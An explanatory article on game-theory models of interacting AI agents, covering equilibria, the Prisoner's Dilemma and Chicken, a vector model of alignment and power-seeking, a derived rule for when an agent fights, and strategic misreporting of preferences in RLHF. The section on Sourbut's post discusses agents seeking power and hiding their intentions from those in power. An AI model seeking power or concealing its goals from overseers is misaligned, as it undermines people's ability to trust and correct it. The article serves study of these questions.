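# Game-theoretic models of conflict, power and alignment among AI agents

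## What a game-theoretic model of interacting agents contains

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its first general form in 1944, and economists, biologists and political scientists have since applied it to markets, animal contests and nuclear deterrence. It also applies to AI agents, which are programs that act on someone's behalf and often interact with programs acting for others. When these agents pursue different goals, researchers can use game theory to study how far the goals agree, how much power each agent has, and whether the agents will settle or fight.

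Suppose two AI agents have to divide 100 hours of computing time on a shared cluster. One acts for a drug laboratory and the other for a weather service. These are the agents' *principals*, the parties they act for. Each agent sends the cluster's scheduler either an honest request, for the hours its principal needs, or a padded one, for more, and neither sees the other's request before sending its own. The laboratory's agent has to plan around a load that depends on the other agent, which is making the same calculation about it. If a fixed timetable set that load, the laboratory's agent would face an ordinary planning problem.

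### Players, actions, outcomes and information

The simplest description of such a situation is the *normal form*, or strategic form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), it consists of a set of players, with a set of actions and a utility function for each. The players here are the two agents, and each has two actions, honest and padded. An outcome is one action from each player, so this game has four outcomes. A player's utility function gives every outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the player prefers. The function takes both agents' actions as input because each agent's result depends on the other's choice.

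The agent is the player, and its preferences may differ from its principal's. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) therefore gives agents and principals separate utilities for the same actions. For now, we assume that each agent has the same preferences as its principal.

A model also has to specify what the players know. Under *complete information*, they know who is playing, what each player can do, and how each values the outcomes. *Perfect information* means that each player, when it acts, has seen everything that has happened so far. Moves count as simultaneous if the players choose without knowing each other's choices, even if they act at different times. For example, if the laboratory's agent files its request on Monday and the weather agent files on Friday without having seen that request, they have moved simultaneously. When a later player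 does see earlier moves, game theorists usually draw the game as a tree. A strategy is then a complete plan, with an action for every point at which the player might have to choose.

### What the utility numbers mean

Many theorists follow the economist Paul Samuelson and define utility as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to make more probable, which need not be pleasure or satisfaction. They want the theory to cover, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, "a person, a bear, a bee, a firm or a country". Under this definition, the theory can also cover an AI system without anyone having to decide whether the system has a mind.

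When chance isn't involved, only the order of an agent's utilities matters, so 3, 2 and 1 carry the same information as 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. When chance is involved, the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter too. Suppose the weather agent assigns 0 to getting no hours, 6 to getting 40 hours and 10 to getting all 100. It will choose 40 hours for certain over a coin flip between all 100 and none, because the flip has an expected utility of 5. Doubling every utility and adding 7 gives 7, 19 and 27. The flip then has an expected utility of 17, so the agent still takes the 40 hours. In general, if u is an agent's utility function, then a·u + b describes the same preferences for any positive a and any b.

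This freedom to rescale utilities is harmless when describing a single agent, but it complicates comparisons between agents. If the laboratory's agent assigns some outcome a utility of 8 and the weather agent assigns it 4, the laboratory's agent doesn't necessarily care more, because multiplying all of either agent's utilities by a hundred would change none of its choices. According to *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002), the orthodox view in economics is that comparisons of utility between people have no empirical meaning.

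Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argued that comparisons of utility between people are meaningful even though they can be mistaken. For example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert can ask which friend would enjoy it most, and may get the answer wrong. Adding up utilities requires a common unit, so that one person's gain can be compared with another's, but no common zero point. His defence rests on the idea that one set of psychological laws, together with facts about each person's genes, education and experience, determines what everyone gets out of a given situation. It is doubtful that this applies to AI agents, which need not share a psychology with each other or with anyone else. Modellers mostly use a convention instead. Sourbut and colleagues, for instance, shift each utility function by a constant and divide it by a measure of its size before comparing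 two of them, and they note that many such normalisations are possible.

### Equilibrium, efficiency and welfare

A *pure strategy* picks one action for certain, and a *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each action. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player will lose if the opponent can predict their choice, so each does best to mix, showing heads with probability one half. These probabilities can be read as actual randomising or as the other players' uncertainty about what a player will do.

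A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected utility available against what the others are doing. When every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, the strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, after the mathematician John Nash. With two players, the pair (a, b) is an equilibrium if

u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every strategy a′ open to player 1, and
u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, b′) for every strategy b′ open to player 2.

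Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. Matching pennies, for example, has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but the outcome may still be bad for the players. Two common standards for judging outcomes are Pareto efficiency and welfare. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no other available outcome is better for some player and worse for none, which can be checked without comparing one player's utility with another's. *Welfare* is the sum or average of the players' utilities, so it does require comparing them, and the result depends on how each player's utility is scaled. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, class directly maximising welfare as a non-game method because it replaces several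 players, each pursuing their own objective, with a single objective.

Players' preferences can range from full agreement to full conflict. In a *common-interest game*, all players rank the outcomes the same way. In a two-player *zero-sum game*, such as matching pennies, one player can gain only what the other loses.

Agents whose interests coincide completely can still end up with a poor outcome. Suppose two agents each get 10 if they both pick the first option, 1 if they both pick the second, and 0 if they pick differently. Both picking the second option is a Nash equilibrium, since either agent would get 0 by switching alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, every outcome is Pareto efficient, because any change that helps one player hurts the other. Such a game therefore cannot produce a *costly conflict*, an outcome that every party likes less than some other available one. Costly conflict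 requires interests that overlap at least partly.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The most famous game of partly overlapping interests came out of the RAND Corporation, the American research institute, where Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. With the payoffs that New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* and many textbooks use, the table looks like this, agent A's utility first in each cell:

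| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent on the shared cluster cooperates by sending an honest request and defects by padding it. If both agents send honest requests, the cluster has room for both. If only one pads its request, the honest request no longer fits. If both pad, most of the cluster's capacity is reserved but unused.

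If agent B cooperates, agent A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for A in both cases, which means it *strictly dominates* cooperating. The same is true for B, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient.

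Promising each other beforehand to send honest requests doesn't help the agents, because nothing enforces the promise and each still does better by breaking it. Letting B move after seeing A's request doesn't help either. B would defect whether A cooperates (getting 5 rather than 3) or defects (getting 1 rather than 0). A can foresee this, so it expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it defects.

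Players don't have to be selfish in the everyday sense to face this dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that players who rationally pursue *any* goals of their own can all end up less successful than if they had not. An agent wholly devoted to a drug laboratory and another wholly devoted to a weather service are as prone to this as two thieves. The result would change if each agent cared about both principals. If each valued an outcome at the sum of the two numbers in its cell, the cells would read 6, 5, 5 and 2 for both agents, and cooperating would dominate. But that would be a different game, because the numbers in a payoff table are already supposed to include everything the player cares about.

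The same table shows that rescaling one agent's utilities can change which outcome has the highest average welfare. Average welfare is 3 when both agents cooperate, 2.5 when only one defects and 1 when both defect, so mutual cooperation ranks first. Multiplying all of B's utilities by ten doesn't change B's behaviour, the equilibrium or the set of Pareto-efficient outcomes. But average welfare is now 16.5 under mutual cooperation and 25 when B exploits A, so the outcome in which B exploits A ranks first.

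### Chicken

If the two lowest payoffs in the table are swapped, so that a lone cooperator gets 1 and two defectors get 0, the game becomes Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. The cluster example would take this form if the scheduler cancelled the entire block whenever the two requests exceeded 100 hours.

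| | B yields | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A presses** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Neither action dominates, because an agent does best to press when the other yields and to yield when the other presses. The game has two equilibria in pure strategies, one where A presses and B yields and one where B presses and A yields. Both are Pareto efficient, but A prefers the first and B prefers the second. If each plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both press and end up worse off than in either equilibrium.

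There is a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. If B presses with probability p, then A expects 5(1 − p) from pressing and 3(1 − p) + p from yielding. These are equal when p is 2/3. If both agents press with this probability, neither can gain by changing its own strategy, and they collide with probability 4/9. Each expects about 1.67, less than the 3 they would get if both yielded. So collisions can happen between agents that know the payoffs and make no mistakes, even though both pressing with certainty is not an equilibrium.

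### Three senses of power

The players' power in a game is built into the actions open to them and the payoffs that follow, so the definition of a game doesn't mention power separately. Modellers who discuss power as a separate concept have meant at least three different things by it.

One sense is *weight in the joint outcome*, meaning how far the result favours what a given agent wants. If the scheduler splits the hours according to who pays for the cluster, and the laboratory pays 70 per cent, the laboratory's agent has the greater weight. The vector model draws each agent as an arrow whose length represents this weight. The problem of scale affects this sense most, because in a plain sum of utilities, multiplying one agent's utilities by ten makes its wishes count ten times as much.

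Power can also mean the *ability to reach many goals*. An agent with money, software tools and open-ended access to the cluster is well placed whether it wants protein simulations or storm forecasts. This kind of power depends on the agent's position, so one can assess it without knowing what the agent wants.

Finally, *strength in bargaining* depends heavily on what happens if talks fail. A weather service with its own spare machine loses little without a deal, so its agent can hold out for a larger share of the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to no deal.

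An agent can have one kind of power and lack another. The laboratory may pay 70 per cent of the bills and still have little bargaining power because its deadline is tonight. Having more options does not always help an agent. In Chicken, an agent that has visibly lost the ability to yield forces the other to yield. This is one reason Sourbut and colleagues do not measure an agent's capability by counting its strategies.

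### Rationality and common knowledge

Standard game theory assumes that players are rational in a narrow technical sense. A rational player can rank the outcomes and work out which actions tend to lead to them, and it picks the action that best serves its ranking given what the others do. It does not need to deliberate consciously. The theory usually also assumes that the game and the players' rationality are *common knowledge*, meaning that every player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end.

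How much of this a prediction needs varies from game to game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent needs to know only its own payoffs, since defecting is better whatever the other does. Nash equilibrium is more demanding. Two rational players will reach an equilibrium in pure strategies if each correctly predicts what the other will do. People often misdescribe this requirement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses in its discussion of equilibrium that common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient. In the common-interest game above, if A expects B to pick the second option while B expects A to pick the first, each responds sensibly to its own belief and both get nothing. Critics of Nash equilibrium have asked where correct beliefs come from when players choose without seeing each other, and the usual answer is a shared history or convention. Two copies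 of one AI model might form correct beliefs about each other more easily than agents from rival developers would.

Results in game theory hold only under their stated assumptions, as Cai and colleagues also emphasise when they apply the theory to AI alignment. Real AI agents will often violate the standard assumptions, and later models relax them in different ways. Delegation games allow an agent to fall short of its best response by a measured amount, and models of war allow each side to hide its strength from the other. Program games instead give players more information than usual by letting each program read the others before it acts.

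## The vector model of alignment, power and conflict

The vector model is much simpler than game-theoretic models and leaves out actions and information. Oliver Sourbut, who later co-wrote the delegation-games paper, described it in *Alignment, conflict, powerseeking*, a short post on the forum LessWrong in November 2023. The post represents each party to a possible conflict as an arrow. The arrow's direction represents the party's preferences, and the balance of power determines its length. Alignment is the angle between two arrows. Conflict uses up some of the total length and changes each party's share of what remains.

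His diagram shows two situations, each with a long blue arrow and a shorter red one. A dashed line marks the projection of the blue arrow onto the red arrow's direction, which represents the part of blue's power that works in red's favour. On the left, the arrows point nearly the same way. Blue is in charge, but most of what blue does suits red, so red has a lot to lose from a fight. On the right, the arrows point in very different directions, so red has little to lose.

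### Seeking power and what it reveals

Sourbut was responding to the idea of *instrumental convergence*, that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same means. The usual example is power, which agents have reason to seek because it helps with most goals. But seeking power can start a conflict, and avoiding costly conflict helps with most goals too. An agent therefore faces a trade-off, which depends on who has power now, how well that party's preferences match the agent's own, how much is at stake, and how likely a conflict is to be destructive. An agent that already likes what the powerful are doing has less reason to challenge them.

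Sourbut argued that observers can also use this reasoning to infer motives from behaviour. When an agent seeks power or escalates a dispute, it reveals something about how much it expects to risk and lose in a conflict, and how well it thinks the existing balance of power serves its goals. The post was prompted by the dispute that month between Sam Altman and OpenAI's board. Sourbut took Altman's willingness to fight the board as strong evidence that Altman saw their goals as meaningfully different, and the board's willingness to fire him as a sign that its members thought so too. Sourbut could not tell whether the difference concerned safety or narrower questions, such as how fast to turn research into products.

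An agent that knows others will draw these inferences has a reason to hide its intentions, and Sourbut attributed surprise coups to this incentive. He expected pretended *misalignment* to be rarer, because an agent that agrees with those in power usually has nobody to deceive. It might still feign opposition to win a third party's support.

Sourbut called the visualisation "overly simple" and added in a footnote that it was "not a terrible fit for some more legit maths". He wrote that the post was more about humans than about AI, and he did not mean to suggest AI systems would fail to see or exploit the usefulness of power.

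### An exact rule for fighting or keeping the peace

The post contains no equations. The formalisation that follows is new here, and Sourbut should not get the credit or the blame for it.

Let the two agents' total power be 1. Agent 1 holds a share p and agent 2 holds 1 − p. Let k be the cosine of the angle between their preferences, so that k is 1 for identical preferences, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Agent 1's own power works entirely in its favour. Each unit of agent 2's power is worth k to agent 1, because k is the length of agent 2's unit arrow when projected onto agent 1's direction. Peace therefore gives agent 1

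p + (1 − p)k.

If the agents fight, the conflict destroys a fraction c of all power and leaves agent 1 with a share q of the rest. Agent 1 then gets

(1 − c)(q + (1 − q)k).

Agent 1 fights if the second number is larger. One can also read q as the probability that agent 1 wins and takes everything that survives. Winning is then worth 1 − c to agent 1 and losing is worth (1 − c)k, which gives the same expected value.

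On the shared cluster, the weather service pays 30 per cent of the costs and gets 30 per cent of the hours, so p = 0.3 for its agent. Suppose the two agents could fight by flooding the scheduler with jobs. The weather agent expects this to waste a fifth of the cluster's capacity (c = 0.2) and to leave each side with half of the rest (q = 0.5). Then:

- peace is worth 0.3 + 0.7k
- conflict is worth 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5k) = 0.4 + 0.4k

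Conflict is better for the weather agent when 0.1 is greater than 0.3k, so it fights only if k is below 1/3. At k = 0.9, when nearly everything the laboratory computes is also useful to the weather service, the weather agent gets 0.93 from peace and 0.76 from conflict. At k = 0, it gets 0.3 from peace and 0.4 from conflict. The laboratory's agent does better with peace in this example whatever the value of k. At k = 0, for instance, it gets 0.7 from peace and 0.4 from conflict.

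For any q at least as large as p, and any c above zero, the threshold is

k* = (q − p − cq) / (q − p + c(1 − q)),

and agent 1 fights if k is below k*. With p fixed at 0.3, the threshold changes as follows:

| Fraction destroyed (c) | Agent 1's share afterwards (q) | Agent 1 fights if k is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
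| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.71 |

Agent 1 is readier to fight when conflict destroys less and when it would win a larger share of power. As c approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1 whenever q is larger than p, so even agents with nearly identical goals will fight if fighting destroys nothing. An agent that would take over everything (q = 1) still keeps the peace when k is above 0.71, because the fifth of the cluster that fighting would destroy is worth more to it than control of the hours it would gain. When preferences are unrelated, agent 1 fights if (1 − c)q is greater than p, meaning that it would have more power after the conflict than before.

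The rule also limits what an observer can learn from escalation. If the weather agent starts a fight and everyone knows that it expected c = 0.2 and q = 0.5, its k must be below 1/3. But an agent with k = 0.5 would also fight if it expected to lose only a tenth of the cluster. Someone who sees the fight but doesn't know the agent's expectations can't tell whether the agent is hostile or optimistic. Sourbut's two inferences, about the expected cost of conflict and about alignment, are therefore hard to separate using a single act.

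When k is negative, an agent may fight even if it gains no share. Suppose conflict destroys a fifth of the cluster and leaves the shares unchanged, so q = p = 0.3. The weather agent fights if k is below −3/7, because the laboratory's large share then does more harm than its own small share does good. Peace is worth less than zero to the weather agent, so it benefits when the resources both agents hold shrink. It would even prefer to see the whole cluster destroyed. Whether a real agent would prefer this depends on whether "nobody has any power" is a neutral outcome for it. The rule needs a zero point, and ordinary utility functions have no natural one.

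### Vectors of size and vectors of tactics

In the fight-or-not rule, the damage c is a given number. *The Foundations of Political Realism* (Poulshock, 2019) presents a model in which the damage depends on what the agents do. Its subject is political realism, the view that the pursuit of power is central to politics, and its agents are states or other political units.

A *size vector* lists how much power each agent has. Each agent's *tactic vector* shows how it divides its power among all the agents, including itself. Positive entries are constructive actions, such as trade or military aid, and negative entries are attacks. The absolute values of the entries add up to 1. The direction of a tactic vector thus describes what an agent does to others, unlike the direction of an arrow in Sourbut's picture, which describes what the agent wants.

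At each step, the power an agent keeps is multiplied by λ ≤ 1. Each unit spent helping another agent adds β > 1 units to the recipient, and each unit spent attacking removes μ > β units from the target. Poulshock used λ = 1, β = 2 and μ = 3, and had each agent always keep 90 per cent of its power. Suppose two agents of size 10 each keep 9 units and spend 1 on the other. If they help each other, both grow to 9 + 2 = 11. If they attack each other, both shrink to 9 − 3 = 6. If one attacks while the other helps, the attacker ends at 11 and its victim at 6.

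In this example an agent's size at the next step depends only on what the other does to it, so an agent interested only in its own size would have no immediate reason to attack. Poulshock's agents also want others to be weak. The utility of agent i is

uᵢ = sᵢ^α / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²),

where s stands for size and α, which is above 2, is 2.25 in his simulations. Squaring the sizes makes concentrated rivals worse than scattered ones, since five rivals of size 1 add 5 to the denominator and a single rival of size 5 adds 25. Applied to the two agents above, the formula gives each about 0.91 after mutual help and 0.78 after mutual attack. A lone attacker gets 1.40 and its victim 0.36. Over a single step this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and Poulshock himself likened two-agent structures to the repeated version of that game.

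With three or more agents, the model can also represent alliances. Poulshock ranked arrangements by an agent's score, which is its utility summed over future steps, with later steps counting for less. Among agents of equal size, two that allied raised their score by a factor of 2.7. The factor was 4.7 when a much larger agent was also present. He also found that in some arrangements that looked peaceful, one of two great powers could raise its score by attacking the other. This *latent tension* appeared when the two differed slightly in size and disappeared when they were roughly equal.

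These results depend heavily on Poulshock's modelling choices. He wrote that he picked the parameter values because they seemed to produce the desired behaviour. The score also depends on all agents keeping their current tactics forever, an assumption he called implausible. He did not specify how agents choose their tactics, and he assumed that a fight occurs whenever one agent wants it, as in the fight-or-not rule.

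In *National Power as Network Flow* (2022), Poulshock fitted the model to data on 193 countries from 1995 to 2020, using national wealth as a proxy for power and trade as a proxy for constructive action. He estimated β at 1.392. To estimate μ, he compared military spending in civil wars with the resulting loss of national wealth, and got about 30, ten times the value in his earlier simulations. He acknowledged that this method was far from perfect, and that testing the model on the data used to fit it did not validate it. If the estimate of μ is even roughly right, c in the fight-or-not rule can be far larger than what the combatants spend on fighting. The fitted model calculates how states' power changes given their trade and military policies, but does not predict those policies.

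### When people can misreport their vectors

So far, the model has taken everyone's preferences as given. But in many systems people have to report their preferences, and they may do better by reporting false ones. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied this problem for a proposal about self-driving cars. In the Moral Machine project, millions of people had judged whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed in 2018 to infer a preference vector for each participant from these judgments, average the vectors, and have the car choose the option that scored higher under the average vector.

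Feffer and colleagues considered a majority and a minority, each with one vector shared by all its members. They calculated that if the difference between two options is equally likely to point in any direction, two people whose vectors are θ degrees apart rank a random pair the same way with probability 1 − θ/180. At 90 degrees, where the cosine is 0, they agree half the time.

Even with honest reports, the minority wins less than its share of the disputed cases. By their formula, a 30 per cent minority wins about 28 per cent of disputes when the groups are 60 degrees apart, 21 per cent at 120 degrees and 13 per cent at 150 degrees. This happens because the average vector leans towards the longer of the two arrows, and leans further as the angle between them grows.

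The minority can win more disputes by lying about its vector. If the majority reports honestly and the minority's true vector is 150 degrees away, the minority does better to report a vector about 115 degrees away, which raises its share of won disputes from 13 to 17 per cent. Appearing less opposed to the majority helps because a nearly opposite vector would mostly shorten the average instead of turning it. If individuals are weighted equally, a minority with population share α can turn the average away from the majority's reported vector by at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)), or about 25 degrees here.

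But the majority can misreport too, and it can always choose a report that puts the average exactly where it wants. In equilibrium, the minority reports a vector at right angles to the majority's true preferences, and the majority reports one about 25 degrees from its true preferences, on the other side. For example, if the majority's true vector is (1, 0), the minority reports (0, 1) and the majority reports roughly (0.90, −0.43). Weighting these by 0.3 and 0.7 gives (0.63, 0), which points exactly in the majority's true direction, so the minority now loses every dispute.

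This equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true vectors is smaller than 180 degrees minus that maximum turn, or about 155 degrees for a 30 per cent minority. Beyond that angle, no equilibrium in pure strategies exists, and each side always has a reason to change its report. The range with no equilibrium grows as the groups become more equal in size. With the same true vectors and population shares, the minority's share of won disputes falls from as much as 28 per cent under honest reporting to zero under strategic reporting.

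Every report in this game has length 1, so people can lie only about direction. When they can also exaggerate how much they care, one person can do a great deal of damage. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that train an AI system on people's choices between pairs of outputs. In the paper's example, one participant who disagrees with all the others pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. The system then gives up things people want to get more of that feature, and average welfare can fall almost to zero.

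A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with n participants can do n times worse than the best policy. They proposed taking the median of people's estimated vectors, one coordinate at a time, and allowing cautiously for estimation error. With enough data and added assumptions about which outcomes the system can reach, this method is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best policy as the number of people grows. In the two-group setting, though, Feffer and colleagues found that a median always picks what the majority wants, even when everyone reports honestly.

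They judged *random dictatorship* more favourably. Under this rule, the system picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. A 30 per cent minority then wins 30 per cent of disputes, and nobody has a reason to lie. Critics usually object that this leaves too much to chance. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) showed that designers need not hold a lottery, because a single model with randomised answers can match the lottery's expected effects exactly or as closely as they like. It also showed that ordinary training on pooled human feedback is equivalent to random dictatorship if people answer without error, each person has the same weight on every question, and the training questions match those the model later faces. Each answer then counts as one vote, so people gain nothing by exaggerating.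 When answers are noisy, people who care more answer more consistently, and exaggeration can matter again.

However, counting votes ignores how strongly people hold their preferences. In the worst case, a random dictatorship achieves only a tiny fraction of the best possible welfare, because a majority with mild preferences overrides a few people who care intensely. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find this pattern in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and crash dilemmas, where the welfare loss was limited.

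### What the arrows assume

Researchers have begun to measure agents' directions. *Utility Engineering* (2025) compared the utility vectors of language models and found higher cosines between the more capable ones. These cosines depend on which outcomes the researcher includes. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), which defines alignment as a correlation between two objectives, therefore makes the choice of situations part of the definition. Sourbut's picture and the rule built on it treat each agent's direction as fixed, but directions can also change while agents interact. In the simulations of *Interactive Alignment* (2026), agents revise their written principles after each round based on what happened, which causes their alignment to drift. An agent that expects its rival's direction to drift away from its own might fight now, even at a cosine where it would otherwise stay at peace.

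A vector's length raises a similar problem, because it puts all of an agent's power on one scale. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concluded that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but that the claim may predict little, partly because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring.

The rule also models only one agent's decision at a time. The weather agent compares peace with conflict as if the laboratory's agent would do nothing, although that agent could strike first or give way. In Chicken, a player's best action depends on what they expect the other player to do. The preference vectors don't show who controls which choices, so two games with the same vectors can end differently.

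The agents also cannot make each other offers. At k = 0 in the cluster example, the weather agent fights to raise its payoff from 0.3 to 0.4, and the laboratory agent's payoff falls from 0.7 to 0.4. Both would have done better if the laboratory's agent had transferred some hours to the weather agent instead.

Finally, both agents are assumed to know p, q, c and k and to use the same values in the rule. Under this assumption, they can never both want to fight, because conflict changes the sum of their payoffs from 1 + k to (1 − c)(1 + k), which is never larger. If their preferences are exactly opposite, both sums are zero, so any gain to one agent is an equal loss to the other.

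This protection disappears when the agents make separate estimates. At k = 0 and c = 0.2, the weather agent fights if it expects to get more than 37.5 per cent of what survives, and the laboratory's agent fights if it expects more than 87.5 per cent. Both can expect enough to fight if each has private information about its own strength.

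## Measuring how far agents' interests agree

The fight-or-not rule takes the cosine k as given, but in a game someone has to calculate it from the payoffs. A common-interest game should clearly get the highest score and a zero-sum game the lowest, but researchers disagree about the games in between, which include the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken.

Jacob Stavrianos and his mentor Alex Turner, who studies why AI systems might seek power, wanted a score for how far agents' interests agree so that they could work out when power is scarce among agents. Turner listed some properties the score should probably have. Rescaling one player's utilities should not change it. It may have to depend on what the players do as well as on the payoff table. A's alignment with B may also have to be scored separately from B's alignment with A. For example, if A always cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma while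 B always defects, A seems aligned with B but not the reverse.

### Correlation between payoffs

The obvious measure, the cosine between the players' utility vectors, can change even when their preferences don't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the outcomes ordered as mutual cooperation, only B defects, only A defects, and mutual defection, A's vector is (3, 0, 5, 1) and B's is (3, 5, 0, 1). The cosine between them is 10/35, or 0.29, which suggests mild agreement. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves both players' preferences the same but raises the cosine to 0.96.

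The remedy is to centre each vector by subtracting its average, here 2.25. The vectors become (0.75, −2.25, 2.75, −1.25) and (0.75, 2.75, −2.25, −1.25), and the cosine is now −10.25/14.75, or about −0.69. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient,

k = Cov(u_A, u_B) / √(Var(u_A) · Var(u_B)).

The covariance in the numerator, −2.56, has the right sign, but multiplying B's payoffs by ten would change it to −25.6 and leave the correlation at −0.69. The correlation is 1 in a common-interest game where the players have the same payoffs, and −1 in a zero-sum game. It is −0.08 in Chicken, much higher than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, largely because both players rank a collision last.

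Turner's main objection was that correlation gives every cell of the table equal weight, including cells that no sensible player would ever reach. Suppose A picks the row and B picks the column in this game:

| | B left | B right |
|---|---|---|
| **A top** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **A bottom** | −0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |

Top is better for A whatever B does, and B then picks right, so both get 2. The correlation between their payoffs is 0.93, which indicates near-perfect agreement. If we replace the bottom-left cell with −10 for A and 10 for B, both players make the same choices and still get 2. But the correlation falls to −0.98, which indicates near-perfect opposition, even though the players never reach the changed cell.

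A LessWrong user called jonasmoss made the same complaint in statistical terms, saying that correlating payoffs across the cells assumes, without any reason to, that players choose their actions uniformly at random. One reply is to use a different distribution, as *The Axiom of Consent* allows. For example, if both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma defect 90 per cent of the time, the correlation is −0.51. But this fails in the case where one would most like to use it, when both players defect for certain. Only one outcome then occurs, so neither payoff varies and the correlation is undefined.

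Turner also objected that correlation is the same in both directions and ignores how the players behave. Some participants thought the measure should ignore behaviour, since they defined utility as whatever a player maximises. Turner replied that an agent can have preferences without always acting on them well, and he wanted a score that covered such agents too. If the payoffs record only what would be good for a player, they don't determine how it behaves.

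### Who controls which outcome

Even if the payoffs include everything the players care about, their correlation doesn't capture who makes the choice, which can affect the players' total payoff. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives a simple example, the Sacrifice game. One player chooses between declining, which gives both players $0, and making a sacrifice, which costs that player $1 and gives the other $3. The correlation is −1 because there are only two outcomes and the players rank them in opposite orders. The player with the choice declines, and both get nothing. If the other player makes the choice instead, it picks the sacrifice, and the pair are $2 better off in total. The payoff vectors are identical in the two cases, so the correlation is too.

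The same thing can happen when both players have a choice. The table below contains the four payoff pairs of the Prisoner's Dilemma in different places:

| | B left | B right |
|---|---|---|
| **A top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A bottom** | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |

B does better by playing left whatever A does, getting 3 rather than 1 if A plays top and 5 rather than 0 if A plays bottom. A can work this out, and its best reply to left is top, which gives it 3 rather than 0. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore top and left, with payoffs of (3, 3), whereas the equilibrium payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma are (1, 1).

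Rearranging the cells only changes the order in which the vectors list the outcomes, so their lengths and their cosine of −0.69 stay the same. Any score that depends only on which payoff pairs a game contains must be the same for both games.

The two games differ in which outcomes each agent can reach by changing only its own action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either agent can move from (3, 3) to the outcome that gives it 5. In the rearranged game, A can move from (3, 3) only to (0, 5), and B only to (1, 1). Each agent would still prefer the outcome that gives it 5 and the other 0, but neither can reach it alone from (3, 3).

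I think the correlation k correctly measures preferences, which are the same in these two games. But vectors over outcomes omit who controls which outcome, so we cannot predict from k alone whether two agents will end up in a damaging conflict. A designer who cannot change the agents' goals may therefore still be able to improve the result by changing which actions each of them can take.

### Welfare attained and welfare available

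Stavrianos and Turner approached the problem through welfare. For any outcome a that the players reach, they noted that

Σ uᵢ(a) ≤ max Σ uᵢ ≤ Σ max uᵢ.

The left-hand term is the total welfare the players attain. The middle term is the highest total that any single outcome offers. The right-hand term is what they would get if each could somehow have its own favourite outcome at the same time. Stavrianos and Turner called the left-hand inequality the Coordination Inequality and the right-hand one the Alignment Inequality. The terms for the games so far are as follows, with payoffs of 1 and −1 in matching pennies:

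| Game and result | Attained | Best joint welfare | Sum of separate bests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, both defect | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Rearranged game, top left | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Chicken, mixed equilibrium | 3.33 | 6 | 10 |
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Common-interest game, both pick the worse option | 2 | 20 | 20 |

The shortfall in matching pennies comes entirely from opposed interests, since every outcome has the same total payoff, while the shortfall in the common-interest game comes entirely from poor coordination. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each source accounts for 4 points. Rearranging the game's cells closes the gap between attained and best joint welfare, which is the part due to poor coordination, and leaves the part due to opposed interests unchanged. Later work on delegation games made a similar distinction between alignment and capability.

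Stavrianos and Turner's alignment score is the middle term minus the right-hand one. It is zero if a single outcome is every player's favourite, and negative otherwise. Both versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma score −4, and so does Chicken. Like correlation, the score therefore doesn't depend on who controls what, and only the other gap does.

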